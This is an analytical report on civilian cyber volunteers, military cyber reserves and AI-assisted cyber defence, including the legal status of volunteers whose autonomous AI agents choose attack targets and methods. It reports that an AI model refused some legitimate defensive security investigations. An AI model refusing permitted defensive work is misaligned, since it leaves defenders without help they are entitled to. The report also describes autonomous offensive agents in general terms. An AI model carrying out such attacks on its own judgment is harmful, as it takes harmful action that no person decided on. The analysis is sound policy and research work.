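States are responsible for volunteers they instruct. They must also not encourage violations, must take feasible steps to prevent them on their territory, and must prosecute war crimes. In 2025 Rodenhäuser and colleagues advised states to avoid bringing civilians close to hostilities where they can and, if they do involve civilians, to make them part of the armed forces or at least tell them about the risks and their obligations. A public list of targets that anyone can act on doesn't bring volunteers into the armed forces or inform them of these risks and obligations.

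Enforcement is weak. The rules restate existing obligations, but someone still has to investigate and prosecute violations, and a government at war has little incentive to prosecute hackers who are helping its own side.

### When an AI agent chooses the method

Saito and colleagues argue that AI agents make the causation condition harder to apply. Of the three volunteers they compare, the first asks a language model to help write an attack script, then runs it personally. The second lets an agent propose each step but approves every one. These two fit the existing test because a person still makes the decisions that cause the harm.

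The third volunteer tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, starts them and walks away. Over hours or days, the agents choose the target machines, write the attack code and adapt to the defences. Saito and colleagues conclude that many steps separate the volunteer's act from the harm. The rule for joint operations does not make the volunteer a direct participant either, because no one else takes part and nobody had planned a specific operation when the agents were started. By default, the volunteer would then count as only an indirect participant, like someone who finances weapons.

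Saito and colleagues distinguish AI agents from computer worms, which also act by themselves after release. They argue that a worm's programmer remains the direct cause of what it does because the programmer fixes its rules in advance, whereas an agent makes new decisions based on what it discovers. To measure this difference, they rank instructions on five levels, from the first, where the person specifies the target, the method and every step, to the fifth, where the person gives only an objective and the system chooses the rest.

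They probably overstate the gap in the law. A financier is only an indirect participant partly because somebody else must still decide to attack, whereas nobody else decides anything after the third volunteer presses start. The volunteer doesn't know what method will be used, but someone who lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it, and it is unclear why not knowing the method should matter more than not knowing the victim. The example also names the organisation to attack, which seems to put it at the fourth level, where Saito and colleagues think the existing test is strained but still usable. The difficulty may be limited to vaguer orders, such as "weaken the enemy's logistics".

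The argument about timing is more persuasive. If participation ends when the agents start, the enemy may lawfully attack the volunteer only during a few minutes of typing. If it lasts as long as the agents run, the volunteer could lose protection for days, even while asleep or at work. The comparison with a mine favours the shorter period, although agents, unlike mines, keep choosing new targets.

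Saito and colleagues know of no civilian hacker in the Russia–Ukraine war who has used AI agents in this way. The technical barrier is now low, since in 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended test network without human help. They propose that companies hosting agents record how specific each user's instructions were, but acknowledge that this would miss people who run the software on their own computers.

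Volunteers can mostly avoid the problem if their agents only scan, repair and restore the civilian networks they are defending. An instruction to "stop the attack" could be too broad if the agent can act outside those networks, because the agent might disable a foreign server and the volunteer would then have attacked someone without deciding to.

### Ukraine's planned cyber reserve

Ukraine has been trying to move from improvised volunteering to a formal cyber force. Draft law 12349, introduced in December 2024, would create Cyber Forces within the armed forces, along with a reserve of civilian specialists. Parliament approved it at first reading on 9 October 2025 with 255 votes. NV's *Ukraine moves to form Cyber Forces within Armed Forces* (2025) reported that the reservists could join temporarily without taking military status.

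The wording of the text later changed, and its substance may have too. 24 Канал's *Высокие зарплаты и серьезные задачи* (2026), a June report on the version for second reading, describes a "military reserve" whose members would go through professional selection. They could work from anywhere in the world if they had the technical means and an order from their commanders. IT companies and volunteer organisations could also assist the force.

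The member of parliament Oleksandr Fedienko told dev.ua (2026) that the bill would give reservists who are not military personnel the protection of combatants. But a Ukrainian law cannot guarantee that protection alone, because the Geneva Conventions set the conditions for it. Reservists whom the law incorporates into the armed forces would have a strong claim to it, while those who stayed civilians would have a weaker one, especially if they worked alone from a flat abroad.

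Fedienko also hoped the status would help if Russia tried to use the International Criminal Court against people who had taken part in cyber operations. It would help less than he suggests, because combatant immunity covers only lawful acts of war. The status would be more useful to a reservist whom Russia captured and tried for attacking a military system.

The bill had not become law by November 2026. In January, officials had met to align the positions of the General Staff, the defence ministry, military intelligence and members of parliament, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Coordination meeting to align positions on Draft Law of Ukraine No. 12349* (2026). On 10 November, Таран (2026) complained in *Кібервійська України воюють без закону* that the bill remained stuck while parliament quickly advanced one for a space force that did not yet exist. Таран,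 a serviceman, estimates that military cyber units did $220 million in direct damage to Russia in 2025. He does not explain how he reached this figure, which excludes the IT Army.

### Volunteers against AI-assisted attacks

Ukraine's defensive volunteers attracted less attention than the IT Army but are more relevant to other countries. *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks* (Ilves and Rogers, 2026) describes how thousands of IT specialists offered to help protect Ukrainian systems after the invasion. Most came from an informal community of private-sector workers. They used chat groups and personal contacts to coordinate and to match people to tasks by skill. This worked quickly because the specialists already trusted one another, much as Estonian specialists had in 2007.

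Volunteers would now face different attacks. Russian hackers use AI agents that move from machine to machine inside a network and report to human operators, who decide whether to steal data, install malware or shut a service down. Ilves and Rogers attribute to AI a 2,500% rise in low-severity attacks in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous year, though better detection may account for part of the increase. The targets include notaries and medical institutions, which are unlikely to have large security teams.

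Much of the response that Ilves and Rogers describe is now paid work. Ukraine pays researchers to find weaknesses in government networks with AI, and other AI tools separate real threats from false alerts. Small teams of engineers use specialised models to protect large military units. The volunteers' best-documented contribution was in the first phase of the war, when skilled people volunteered before official bodies could organise them. "Volunteers tire; they move on," Ilves and Rogers write, but they also find that formal bodies still can't match the speed of informal networks.

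In June 2026, Ukraine also gained access to the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of trusted private companies. According to BlackSeaNews' *Україна отримала доступ до Резерву кібербезпеки ЄС*, Ukraine can call in European specialists during large-scale attacks. A single infected computer at a notary's office or clinic would not qualify, so the victim would still depend on its own staff, a Ukrainian agency or a volunteer.

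## Military cyber reserves and competition for the same experts

Ukraine's bill would turn some of the country's cyber volunteers into reservists, whom the state can order to serve. Other countries have been building cyber reserves in peacetime. Commanders can be more certain who will turn up from a reserve than from a volunteer unit. But a reserve recruits from the small group of specialists who already protect banks, hospitals and telephone networks, so calling them up in a national crisis may move defenders around without adding many.

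### What a reservist agrees to

Volunteers in New Jersey's corps are unpaid and can decline any deployment, while reservists commit to a minimum amount of paid service. Britain's recruitment page, *Joint Cyber Reserve Force*, lists a commitment of 19 to 27 days a year, depending on which armed service a person joins. Applicants must be British or Commonwealth citizens, have lived in the United Kingdom for the last ten years, prove exceptional cyber skills and pass a high-level security clearance. They serve in their spare time and at weekends.

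Reservists on these terms provide little routine labour. A hundred of them, each serving the minimum of 19 days a year, would supply 1,900 days, about as much as nine full-time employees. They are valuable mainly because they have rare skills, are already cleared to work on secret networks and must come when the state calls them up.

In Australia, reservists normally agree to their service days, but the Governor-General can order a "call out", which makes service compulsory. The Australian Department of Defence's *Strategic Review of the Australian Defence Force Reserves* (2024) notes that the law protects reservists' civilian jobs during a call out. Reservists have military status, so they would be combatants in a war.

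### Australia's Cyber Reserve Force

Australia's cyber reserve began with a review that two senior officers led from December 2023 to April 2024. They found that the country's Cyber Command had no formal reserve structure. It used reservists to fill vacancies, mostly in staff jobs rather than operations, partly because the rules on entry, selection and pay were suited only to that. They recommended a Reserve Cyber Response Unit adapted from Britain's cyber reserve, which had relaxed some of its recruitment rules and cut basic military training to a minimum.

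In July 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) planned to activate the new force by early 2026. It opened to outside recruits that August. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) is looking for people with experience in fields such as cloud security, digital forensics, incident response, threat intelligence and AI to give specialist advice, support operations and provide surge capacity. The department wants them for missions "at home and abroad", but its announcement does not mention helping local councils or hospitals. A town hit by ransomware would therefore gain much less from this force than from the Ohio Cyber Reserve.

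The new entry route recognises civilian skills and experience. For regular recruits, by contrast, ADF Careers' *Cyber Warfare Specialist* lists an initial service period of six years, a Negative Vetting 2 clearance and a fitness test requiring eight push-ups for men and four for women. The reserve promises fewer barriers for experienced professionals, but its announcement does not specify the clearance, the pay or the number of days.

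It also gives no target size. The 2024 review recommended at least 1,000 additional operational reservists by 2030, but that number covers sea, land, air, space and cyber. Even the combined target is ambitious, because the reserves expected to recruit only 1,011 of the 2,089 people they wanted in 2023–24. Some applicants found other work while they waited for the military to process their applications. Pay was another problem, since part-time reservists earned roughly 30% less than full-time members in a direct comparison. In May 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced a skills-based pay scale for cyber specialists, partly to attract reservists and mid-career people.

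Talia Hedges was the first person to join by the new route, becoming a squadron leader in the air force while keeping a job at Google Cloud. In September the Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that others were going through the process. Hedges had already been a contractor for the department, and it is too early to tell whether the route will attract specialists with no such connection.

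### Separate forces for different tasks

In a 2025 study funded by the Australian defence department, Svantesson and Haataja proposed something much broader than a military reserve. They want a vetted and trained "cybersecurity reserve" for audits and incident response. They would add "cybersecurity citizen guardians", who would need less expertise and do simpler work in a serious crisis, such as keeping a neighbourhood's home networks or the local library online. A third force would gather intelligence from public sources, and a fourth would detect and report foreign propaganda. They also recommend studying whether volunteers should ever spy or carry out cyber attacks, which would expose them to far greater legal risk.

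The 2026 force covers only the expert part of this plan. Dividing the work leaves experts free for tasks such as removing an intruder from a hospital network, because a retired teacher can learn to spot a propaganda campaign or restart a library's router. It also creates new administrative work. Svantesson and Haataja point out that one person might join several forces, whose leaders would then have to agree on how much of that person's time each may ask for.

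### American plans

According to Svantesson and Haataja, the US Army plans to pilot a Civilian Cybersecurity Reserve for Cyber Command. Its members may help stop attacks, secure the Defense Department's systems and carry out operations in cyberspace. The Army would pay for any security clearance they need. The pilot was due to start in 2025 or 2026, and a report afterwards is to recommend whether to change it, extend it or make it permanent. The report must also examine conflicts of interest, which could arise if a member's employer sells security products to the military.

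It is unclear whether the pilot has started or the Army has appointed anyone. The pilot is limited to 50 members, so it could test recruitment and clearance procedures but would add little to national capacity.

The American armed forces have meanwhile expanded their uniformed reserves. DVIDS's *Tip of the Cyber Spear* describes the Air Force Reserve's first squadron for offensive cyber operations, which is to have more than 80 operators, chosen for their military experience and civilian industry expertise. Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that three technology executives joined the Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels that June. They belong to a unit that advises on innovation and modernisation, so their appointments do not show that the civilian pilot has begun.

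The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a more ambitious plan in January 2026. *Operationalizing a Cybersecurity Strategy for the United States* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for a larger "national reserve force", which the government would build by expanding the National Guard's cyber mission and the civilian cyber reserves. In wartime, Cyber Command would also search the control systems of the most important infrastructure for intruders, first using Guard units that already have experience with such systems.

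Other parts of the plan would draw on the same specialists. Kramer and colleagues want security companies and cloud providers to form a corps that continuously helps defend critical infrastructure, and private firms to serve as a cyber reserve in wartime. An analyst at a security company could belong to the Guard, the company's team protecting an electricity grid and the private wartime reserve. All three might include the analyst in their plans, but only one could have the analyst on the day of an attack.

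### Sweden's route from youth club to contract

Sweden tries to enlarge the pool of experts by training people from a young age. The Voluntary Radio Organisation admits children with their guardians' consent but limits those under 15 to non-military activities. Its youth section for cyber security runs an online discussion forum, interactive courses and a camp during the school holidays. Older members learn about communications, command systems and cyber security through technical exercises, and can later sign contracts for posts in total defence.

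Svantesson and Haataja call the youth programme successful, but they do not report how many of its members later signed a contract. The route is also slow, since a 14-year-old who joins a camp this summer might need ten or twelve years to become an experienced incident responder. By then a bank or a telecoms company will probably employ that person and want to keep them at work in a crisis. The contract at least records what the state expects, so planners and the employer can discuss the conflict beforehand.

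### Counting the same expert twice

The 2024 Australian review gives the example of a navy reservist who maintains patrol boats for a defence contractor and does similar work for the navy on reserve days. On paper, this technician counts towards both the industry workforce and the reserve. If the navy called the technician up in a crisis, the contractor would lose the same skills. The reviewers concluded that there would be "no net gain for Defence and possibly a net loss".

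Cyber reserves are especially likely to have this problem because they choose people based on their civilian jobs. DVIDS's *304th Cyber Battalion conducts Over the Horizon Cyber Emergency Deployment Readiness Exercise* says a main advantage of the US Army Reserve is that many of its cyber soldiers work in civilian technology and security. In a national emergency, this overlap could become a weakness.

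Suppose a country has 100 cyber reservists, of whom 60 hold essential security jobs at banks, hospitals and telecoms companies. The other 40 do work that can wait, such as designing products or teaching. If the government calls up all 100, the armed forces gain 100 defenders but essential services lose 60. If it exempts the 60, the armed forces gain only 40. The country gains 40 defenders either way. If ten of those 40 also belong to a volunteer corps that the government expects to use in the same crisis, the reserve adds only 30 to the national total.

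This calculation understates a reserve's usefulness in two ways. Reservists who train at weekends add working hours in normal times, because their employers lose little. Moving an expert can also be worthwhile even if the total stays the same. A bank with 200 security staff might hardly notice losing one person who could greatly help a power company under attack, whereas a hospital with two would lose half its team. Planners therefore need to know what each reservist does and who could replace them, as well as how many have essential jobs.

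Australia lacked this information when the review took place. Reservists did not have to tell the military where they worked, and fewer than 20% had voluntarily given details of their employer or civilian skills. A planner with similar records on 100 cyber reservists could not tell whether they provided 40 additional defenders or 10. The new cyber force should have better records, since applicants have to describe their experience, but people change jobs, so the force would have to keep updating them.

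Australia can also call out nearly 10,000 people who no longer serve, mostly former full-time members of the armed forces. The reviewers wanted to keep such people on the list for ten years instead of five, which would roughly double its length. The government has not yet agreed. A longer list would not solve the problem because, as the reviewers admitted, the military knew little about these people's occupations or ability to serve.

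### Exemptions and agreements with employers

The simplest remedy is to exempt people whose civilian work matters more. Australia did this in January 2020, when it ordered its first compulsory call out under the Defence Act to help fight bushfires. The order exempted emergency service workers and let commanders excuse people facing particular hardship. More than 2,500 reservists responded, which shows that a government can exempt an occupation and still assemble a large force quickly. The review does not report how many people the exemption covered or whether it kept fire crews at full strength.

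Exempting people by occupation would work badly for a cyber reserve. During the pandemic, Australian governments listed "cyber and network security workers" as essential workers. Applying that list to a cyber call out could exempt nearly everyone the force had recruited. The reviewers expected a wartime list to differ from the pandemic one. For a cyber reserve, the list would have to name particular posts, such as the night administrator of a hospital network, and planners would need to agree on those posts with employers before a crisis.

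Agreements with employers can go further. Britain has "sponsored reservists", who work for a military contractor and become soldiers when the armed forces need them. One contractor, FTX Logistics, requires its drivers and mechanics to enlist. They move tanks for the army, do commercial work when the army does not need them and earn 50% more on operations. The Australian navy arranges with employers to enlist commercial tugboat crews for visits by nuclear-powered warships. These employers know in advance which staff they will lose and for what task.

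Such agreements seem to work for tanks and tugs, although the review presents them only as examples and does not measure their results. A security company could promise the state ten named analysts and plan to serve its other customers without them. However, a national cyber attack could make all of those customers call for help on the same day, whereas a warship's visit does not increase the need for tugs in every other harbour. The agreement would add capacity only if the company kept spare staff, for whom it would presumably want payment.

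Legal protection for reservists' jobs is a weaker remedy. *"Analogue" and "Digital" Reserve Forces* argues that a digital reserve needs guarantees for both its members and their employers. A right to return to work protects a reservist who leaves a bank for a month, but it does not help the bank stay secure in the meantime.

### Students and retired experts

Training more people is the only remedy that increases the total number of experts, but Svantesson and Haataja expect Australia's demand for them to keep growing faster than its education system can meet it. They suggest that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, could run its own cadet programme. Students could give some help sooner by doing simpler tasks under supervision, such as listing a town's internet-facing systems while an experienced reservist deals with the intruder.

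Israel provides the best evidence that military training can supply a civilian industry with experts. *"Analogue" and "Digital" Reserve Forces* cites estimates that about a third of the founders and technology chiefs of Israeli cybersecurity firms served in Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, or in related units. Israel relied on compulsory service and a large military intelligence organisation, which few countries could copy just to build a cyber reserve. Double counting is a problem in Israel too, because former conscripts remain in the general reserve until about the age of forty and the state can call them away from those firms.

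Recruiting retired experts competes least with employers. Svantesson and Haataja propose that large companies tell security staff who are about to retire how to join a volunteer force. A retired network administrator is free on weekdays, which almost no other volunteer is, and may know the old systems that small utilities still use. Retirees would need regular training to stay current in newer areas such as cloud security. The proposal is aimed at people over 65, but 65 is the compulsory retirement age in the Australian Defence Force, so most of them would have to join a civilian unit unless the military changed or waived the limit. Svantesson and Haataja report no trial of the idea, but one with a single large employer would be cheap to run.

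## Whether volunteer capacity can keep pace with automated attacks

Students and retired experts would give volunteer units more hours. Whether the units have enough hours depends on how many incidents arrive, how much work each one takes and how much of that work AI can do. A simple model shows how these quantities interact, using illustrative round numbers because the state corps have not published their hours per incident.

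### A corps of 200 volunteers

Suppose a state cyber corps has 200 members who each give eight hours a month, and a typical incident takes 160 person-hours, or four people working a 40-hour week. Its capacity is:

200 × 8 ÷ 160 = 10 incidents per month

Eight hours a month is twelve working days a year, slightly more than the ten Michigan asks for. The formula counts every hour as incident work, but if members spend half their time on training and audits, the corps can handle only five incidents a month.

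A corps with capacity for ten incidents a month cannot accept ten without long delays, because incidents arrive irregularly and volunteer hours unused in a quiet week cannot be saved for a busy one. In the standard textbook model of a queue, incidents arrive at random, vary in length and go to a single team. The average wait before work starts is then the average time per incident multiplied by u/(1−u), where u is the share of capacity in use. This makes the average wait 4 times the average time per incident when u is 80%, and 19 times when u is 95%.

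If the whole corps works as one team, it finishes an incident every three days on average. A town would wait 12 days for help at eight incidents a month and 57 days at 9.5, so 19% more incidents would make the wait almost five times as long. At ten or more, the queue would keep growing. Several teams working in parallel would have shorter waits, but these would also rise steeply near capacity. In practice, towns would pay a firm or rebuild alone rather than wait 57 days, so an overloaded corps might see towns stop calling and mistake this for falling demand.

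AI tools could reduce the work per incident. If they cut it by a factor of k while the number of incidents doubles every T months, the total workload after t months is 2^(t/T)/k times its original level. The workload therefore returns to its original level after T × log2(k) months.

| Work saved per incident | k | Relief if incidents double every 6 months | Relief if they double every 12 months |
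|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.33 | 2.5 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 4 | 12 months | 24 months |

The doubling times are assumptions, and in November 2026 British officials had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of known flaws. The formula also assumes that the tools improve only once. If k doubled every T months, the corps could keep pace for as long as that continued.

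A large speed-up in one task produces a much smaller k for the whole incident. If AI makes investigation four times faster but investigation takes only 40 of the 160 hours, the total falls to 130 hours, a k of 1.23. That offsets less than two months of growth when incidents double every six months.

### A hundred towns at once

A corps that can handle its average monthly workload may still be unable to handle simultaneous attacks. A corps of 200 can form at most 50 teams of four, or about 12 if only a quarter of its members can leave their jobs on a given day. If one flaw in a remote-access product exposed 100 towns at once, about 88 of them would then get no team.

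Even this may be optimistic, because not every member is ready to respond. Wisconsin had 62 qualified responders in 2022, and a quarter of them would make three full teams.

A corps could reach more towns by phoning them before sending teams. If each of 50 available members phoned two towns, they could tell all 100 how to disconnect affected systems, what evidence to keep and how to check whether the backups survived. The corps could then send its 12 teams to the places where an outage is most dangerous. The calls may stop a technician from wiping the evidence or reconnecting an infected machine, though they will not restore a server.

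### The first minutes

Intruders usually break into one machine and then move to others. The security company CrowdStrike measured an average of 48 minutes between these two steps in 2024 (cited in Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026, *From Hype to ROI*). Britain's NCSC wrote in July 2026 that activities such as searching for flaws can now take minutes instead of weeks (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*).

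Volunteers called from their jobs cannot arrive quickly enough to keep pace with an automated attack. In the hypothetical ransomware case, finding four of them took until midday. Even a volunteer who answered at once would have no account on the town's network and no map of it.

Only software already on the network, or staff who watch it day and night, can act in the first minutes of an attack. They need permission beforehand to cut off a machine or lock an account, and volunteers can help a town decide what that permission covers. The town might let the software isolate any office laptop but never the server that handles emergency calls.

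Most of the volunteers' other work can wait a few hours. They can test backups and close unnecessary connections months before an attack. After one, they can find out how far the intruder got, look for hidden ways back in and help the mayor decide what to restore first.

### What trials of AI-assisted defenders found

Companies that sell the tools have reported the largest measured gains. Microsoft tested its phishing agent, which sorts suspicious emails that employees have reported, on 167 outside analysts in a randomised trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and nobody looks at the emails it clears. With an agent that is right about 80% of the time and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain falls to 3.1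 times.

About 83% of the gain came from how the agent arranged the work. Nearly nine in ten reported emails were harmless, so most of the time analysts saved came from skipping emails the agent had cleared. The rest of the gain came from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

Microsoft also tested what happens when the agent is wrong. Researchers labelled some malicious emails as harmless and gave plausible reasons. Analysts who saw these labels missed 46% of the emails, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono concludes that asking people to review what the agent has cleared has little benefit. The result also suggests that volunteer units could instead have one person check a sample of the cleared items without seeing the agent's verdict.

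The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran another trial with Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst. Its *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025) reports gains of 45 to 61% in speed and 22 to 29% in accuracy. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), the organisers randomly assigned 148 participants to work with or without the product on two alerts, one about a cloud storage folder and one about failed logins. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but two alerts are a narrow basis for judging the product, and its maker helped to test it.

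Studies with no vendor involved report smaller or less certain gains. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two researchers spent 14 months working in a university's security operations centre, where most analysts were part-time students. The researchers built an AI assistant that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts the report. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket. To get this figure, the researchers compared measured times with analysts' recollections of how long manual work took.

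These analysts used at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of 108 tickets but kept its verdict in only 67%. The assistant often labelled an alert uncertain when an analyst who knew the university could see that it was harmless, for example because students commonly run such software. Volunteers arriving in an unfamiliar town would also lack this local knowledge, so they would need the town's technician beside them to correct the assistant.

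The analysts hardly used the assistant until the researchers added screenshots of its sources. Before that, the analysts had to repeat its searches to check that the results were real, which cancelled out the time it saved.

### Novices gain more than experts

Inexperienced people seem to benefit most from AI assistance. In a Microsoft trial of its Security Copilot assistant, 149 novices worked about 26% faster and 7% more accurately. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own product, in which participants knew whether they had the tool. Casoria and colleagues cite a randomised trial, probably of the same product, in which experts were about 26% slower with AI on one response task. Experts who already know what to do may lose time reading and correcting the AI's draft.

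Academic studies also found gains for beginners. In *Revealing the True Indicators* (2025), junior analysts extracted technical traces of attacks, such as malicious web addresses, from published threat reports. With a model's suggestions, they spent 43% less time per report and made fewer errors, though the test used only 25 reports.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 people who were not security analysts. Twenty-four of them looked for intrusions in records of network traffic, and found 59% alone and 75% with GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Everyone in this group worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In five cases, a participant abandoned a correct answer because the model gave a wrong one. In the study's other task, judging emails, people followed the model more often when it sounded certain.

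If this pattern holds, AI will do more to increase the number of useful volunteers than to speed up the best ones. Wisconsin, which accepts beginners, could qualify them sooner for simple tasks. DEF CON Franklin would gain less, because its volunteers already had at least ten years of experience and too few utilities were ready to receive them.

In the model, the 30 to 50% savings at the university correspond to a k of 1.4 to 2, or three to six months of relief if incidents double every six months. But those savings apply to sorting alerts, which small organisations mostly leave to paid monitoring services. Casoria and colleagues left containment and recovery out of their cost model because the effort differs from site to site and can last weeks. Those tasks make up much of the 160 hours, and no trial has measured how much volunteers would save on them.

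### Cleaning up after a break-in

Tests of AI working alone show why recovery is harder to speed up. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked ten cloud servers and gave 23 models a copy of each server's disk, along with the alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to work out what the attacker had done and write a repair plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and planned fixes for all the problems on even one server.

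The models were good at following up alerts but often missed changes that had not triggered one. They scored an average of only 58.8% on finding persistence mechanisms, the hidden changes that let an intruder return. They also tended to propose the obvious first repair and leave out the rest. A volunteer team that trusted such a plan could tell a town its network was clean while the attacker still had a way in.

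The test probably understates what a team could do now, because the models worked without an expert to question them and OpenAI has since released its stronger GPT-6 models. The researchers used other models to grade the answers, which adds some uncertainty to the scores.

AI scored higher when it had to answer specific questions about an attack. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on a public training exercise with 31 questions about two simulated incidents, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. However, the exercise dates from 2017, and some models could answer many questions without looking at the evidence, presumably because their training data included the answers. For most questions, the models also received findings from earlier steps, whereas volunteers start an investigation without them.

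The same tests suggest that attackers gain more than defenders from spending more on AI. Raising the spending limit per task from $0.80 to $2.10 increased the score of the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash on hacking exercises from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling its limit on the defensive questions, from $2.10 to $4.20, increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, because success on those questions depended more on choosing the right searches. One model and two exercises are weak evidence for a general rule, but a corps should not expect a larger AI budget to replace people who can choose the right searches.

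### False alarms and the work of checking

False alarms use up volunteers' time even when the model costs almost nothing. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates of 10 to 50% in tests of eight general-purpose models on web applications. The researchers developed specialised agents as an alternative, so they had an interest in showing the weaknesses of general models.

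A British government trial found software weaknesses at low cost, but staff still had to fix them. For a month, teams from nine public organisations used AI to search government code that was already public. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* lists 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let outsiders run commands. The AI usage cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

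Agents produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. The most successful teams gave each model a narrow task and had other models challenge the results before a person saw them. One team still checked every line by hand. If 407 findings took an hour each, checking them would use about a quarter of the model corps's 1,600 monthly hours before any repairs began. A volunteer unit that starts scanning therefore needs to limit how many systems it scans at once.

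### Who can use the strongest models

AI companies restrict access to their models' strongest cyber abilities because attackers could use them too. CSIS notes that in spring 2026, leading American developers at first offered models with these abilities only to trusted companies and government bodies. Models used through ordinary accounts can also refuse legitimate security work. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at hacking exercises and five of 93 defensive investigations. Volunteers need to discover and resolve such refusals before an incident, because a company may not approve wider access in the middle of the night.

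OpenAI has made the broadest offer to small defenders. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme with fewer obstacles for approved users and promises $10 million in usage credits. The credits are for teams that have already found and fixed flaws in open-source software or critical infrastructure, so a new volunteer group would struggle to qualify.

On 3 September 2026 the company announced a much larger programme, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, which Cybersecurity Dive values at $1 billion in subsidised access and training. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* says the $1 billion is not cash, and lists utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers among those eligible. On the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it places in its "Critical" category for cyber capability.

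The training pilot may be the most useful part of the programme for volunteers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes guided training and practical help for a first group of public bodies and water systems, delivered through the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). MS-ISAC already supplies threat information and incident support to thousands of American public bodies. The pilot lasts six months. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that OpenAI has not given the size of the first group. More than 35 security products will also include the company's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A town that already pays for one of these products could benefit without learning to use a model.

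A week later OpenAI and the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, agreed on a discount for federal, state, local and tribal governments. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), they pay no licence fee, which is normally $15 per user a month, and half price for usage. The Ohio Cyber Reserve could presumably use the discount because it is part of the state's militia. Finland's Community Cyber Response Force is not eligible, and it would have trouble signing any company's access agreement because it is an unregistered group.

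Anthropic's main schemes, Project Glasswing and OSS Scanner, serve companies and open-source projects. A small town benefits when maintainers fix software it uses, but neither scheme gives the town's technician an AI model to use during an attack.

### The open letter of August 2026

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations had called for this kind of help in August. Their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns of much more widespread AI-enabled attacks "in the coming months". It urges governments to pay for defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money. It also calls on AI companies to provide model access, "significant funding", training and practical support, especially to infrastructure operators with few resources, and on security companies to help install the tools and check that repairs work.

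IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) points out that the letter's recommendations came with no financial commitments. Wolfgang Goerlich, an adviser at IANS, counted 116 signatories and found no hospital or water utility among them. OpenAI's billion-dollar programme followed within days of that criticism, so at least one signatory has since made a specific offer.

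Summer Craze Fowler, another IANS adviser, argued that model access does not help an organisation whose staff do not know how to use it. AI can behave unpredictably and needs fixed controls around it, and Fowler asked, "Who is building that at a local water company?" Fowler proposed, among other things, a corps of trained defenders. The letter does not mention volunteers, but a state corps could do part of this job by choosing one tool, setting its limits and teaching utilities to use it. This work would be easier to repeat than an incident response, because the second utility could start with the first one's settings.

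### Britain's planned Cyber Shield

Britain's NCSC wants to automate much more of the defence. In July 2026 it published plans for a national "Cyber Shield" in which some AI agents would search for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks. Each organisation would control its own agents, which would exchange information securely with other organisations' agents. The plan also includes automatic scans of important British internet addresses and nationwide blocking of known malicious sites.

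The Cyber Shield could respond in the minutes before volunteers can. If an agent at one hospital recognised an attack, other agents could block its source before the attack reached them. National blocking could also protect a village council even if its only technician had never heard of the scheme.

It is still a plan, and Muncaster reports that the NCSC admits to "significant delivery challenges". The agents have to be reliable and explainable enough for live systems, and organisations have to trust one another with information about their weaknesses. According to Computer Weekly, the first partners will be defenders in government and critical sectors, with more commercial systems to follow. Small organisations may therefore have to wait, and they will need volunteers in the meantime.

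Volunteers would still be needed for some work afterwards. An agent that can block a malicious address can't persuade a council to replace a server that nobody has updated since 2015. The national scans would produce warnings like those the Dutch volunteers at DIVD send, and many recipients would need someone to explain the warnings.

### Victims' data and agents on their networks

A volunteer who pastes a town's server logs into a personal chatbot account may send residents' names, network details and passwords to a company that has no contract with the town. This could breach the confidentiality terms the volunteer has accepted. The corps should agree with the town in advance which AI tools volunteers may use and what data they may enter.

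The British government avoided much of this problem by starting with published code, which departments could share with AI companies with little extra review. Its next phase extends to private code, which is a harder case and more like a town's logs and disks.

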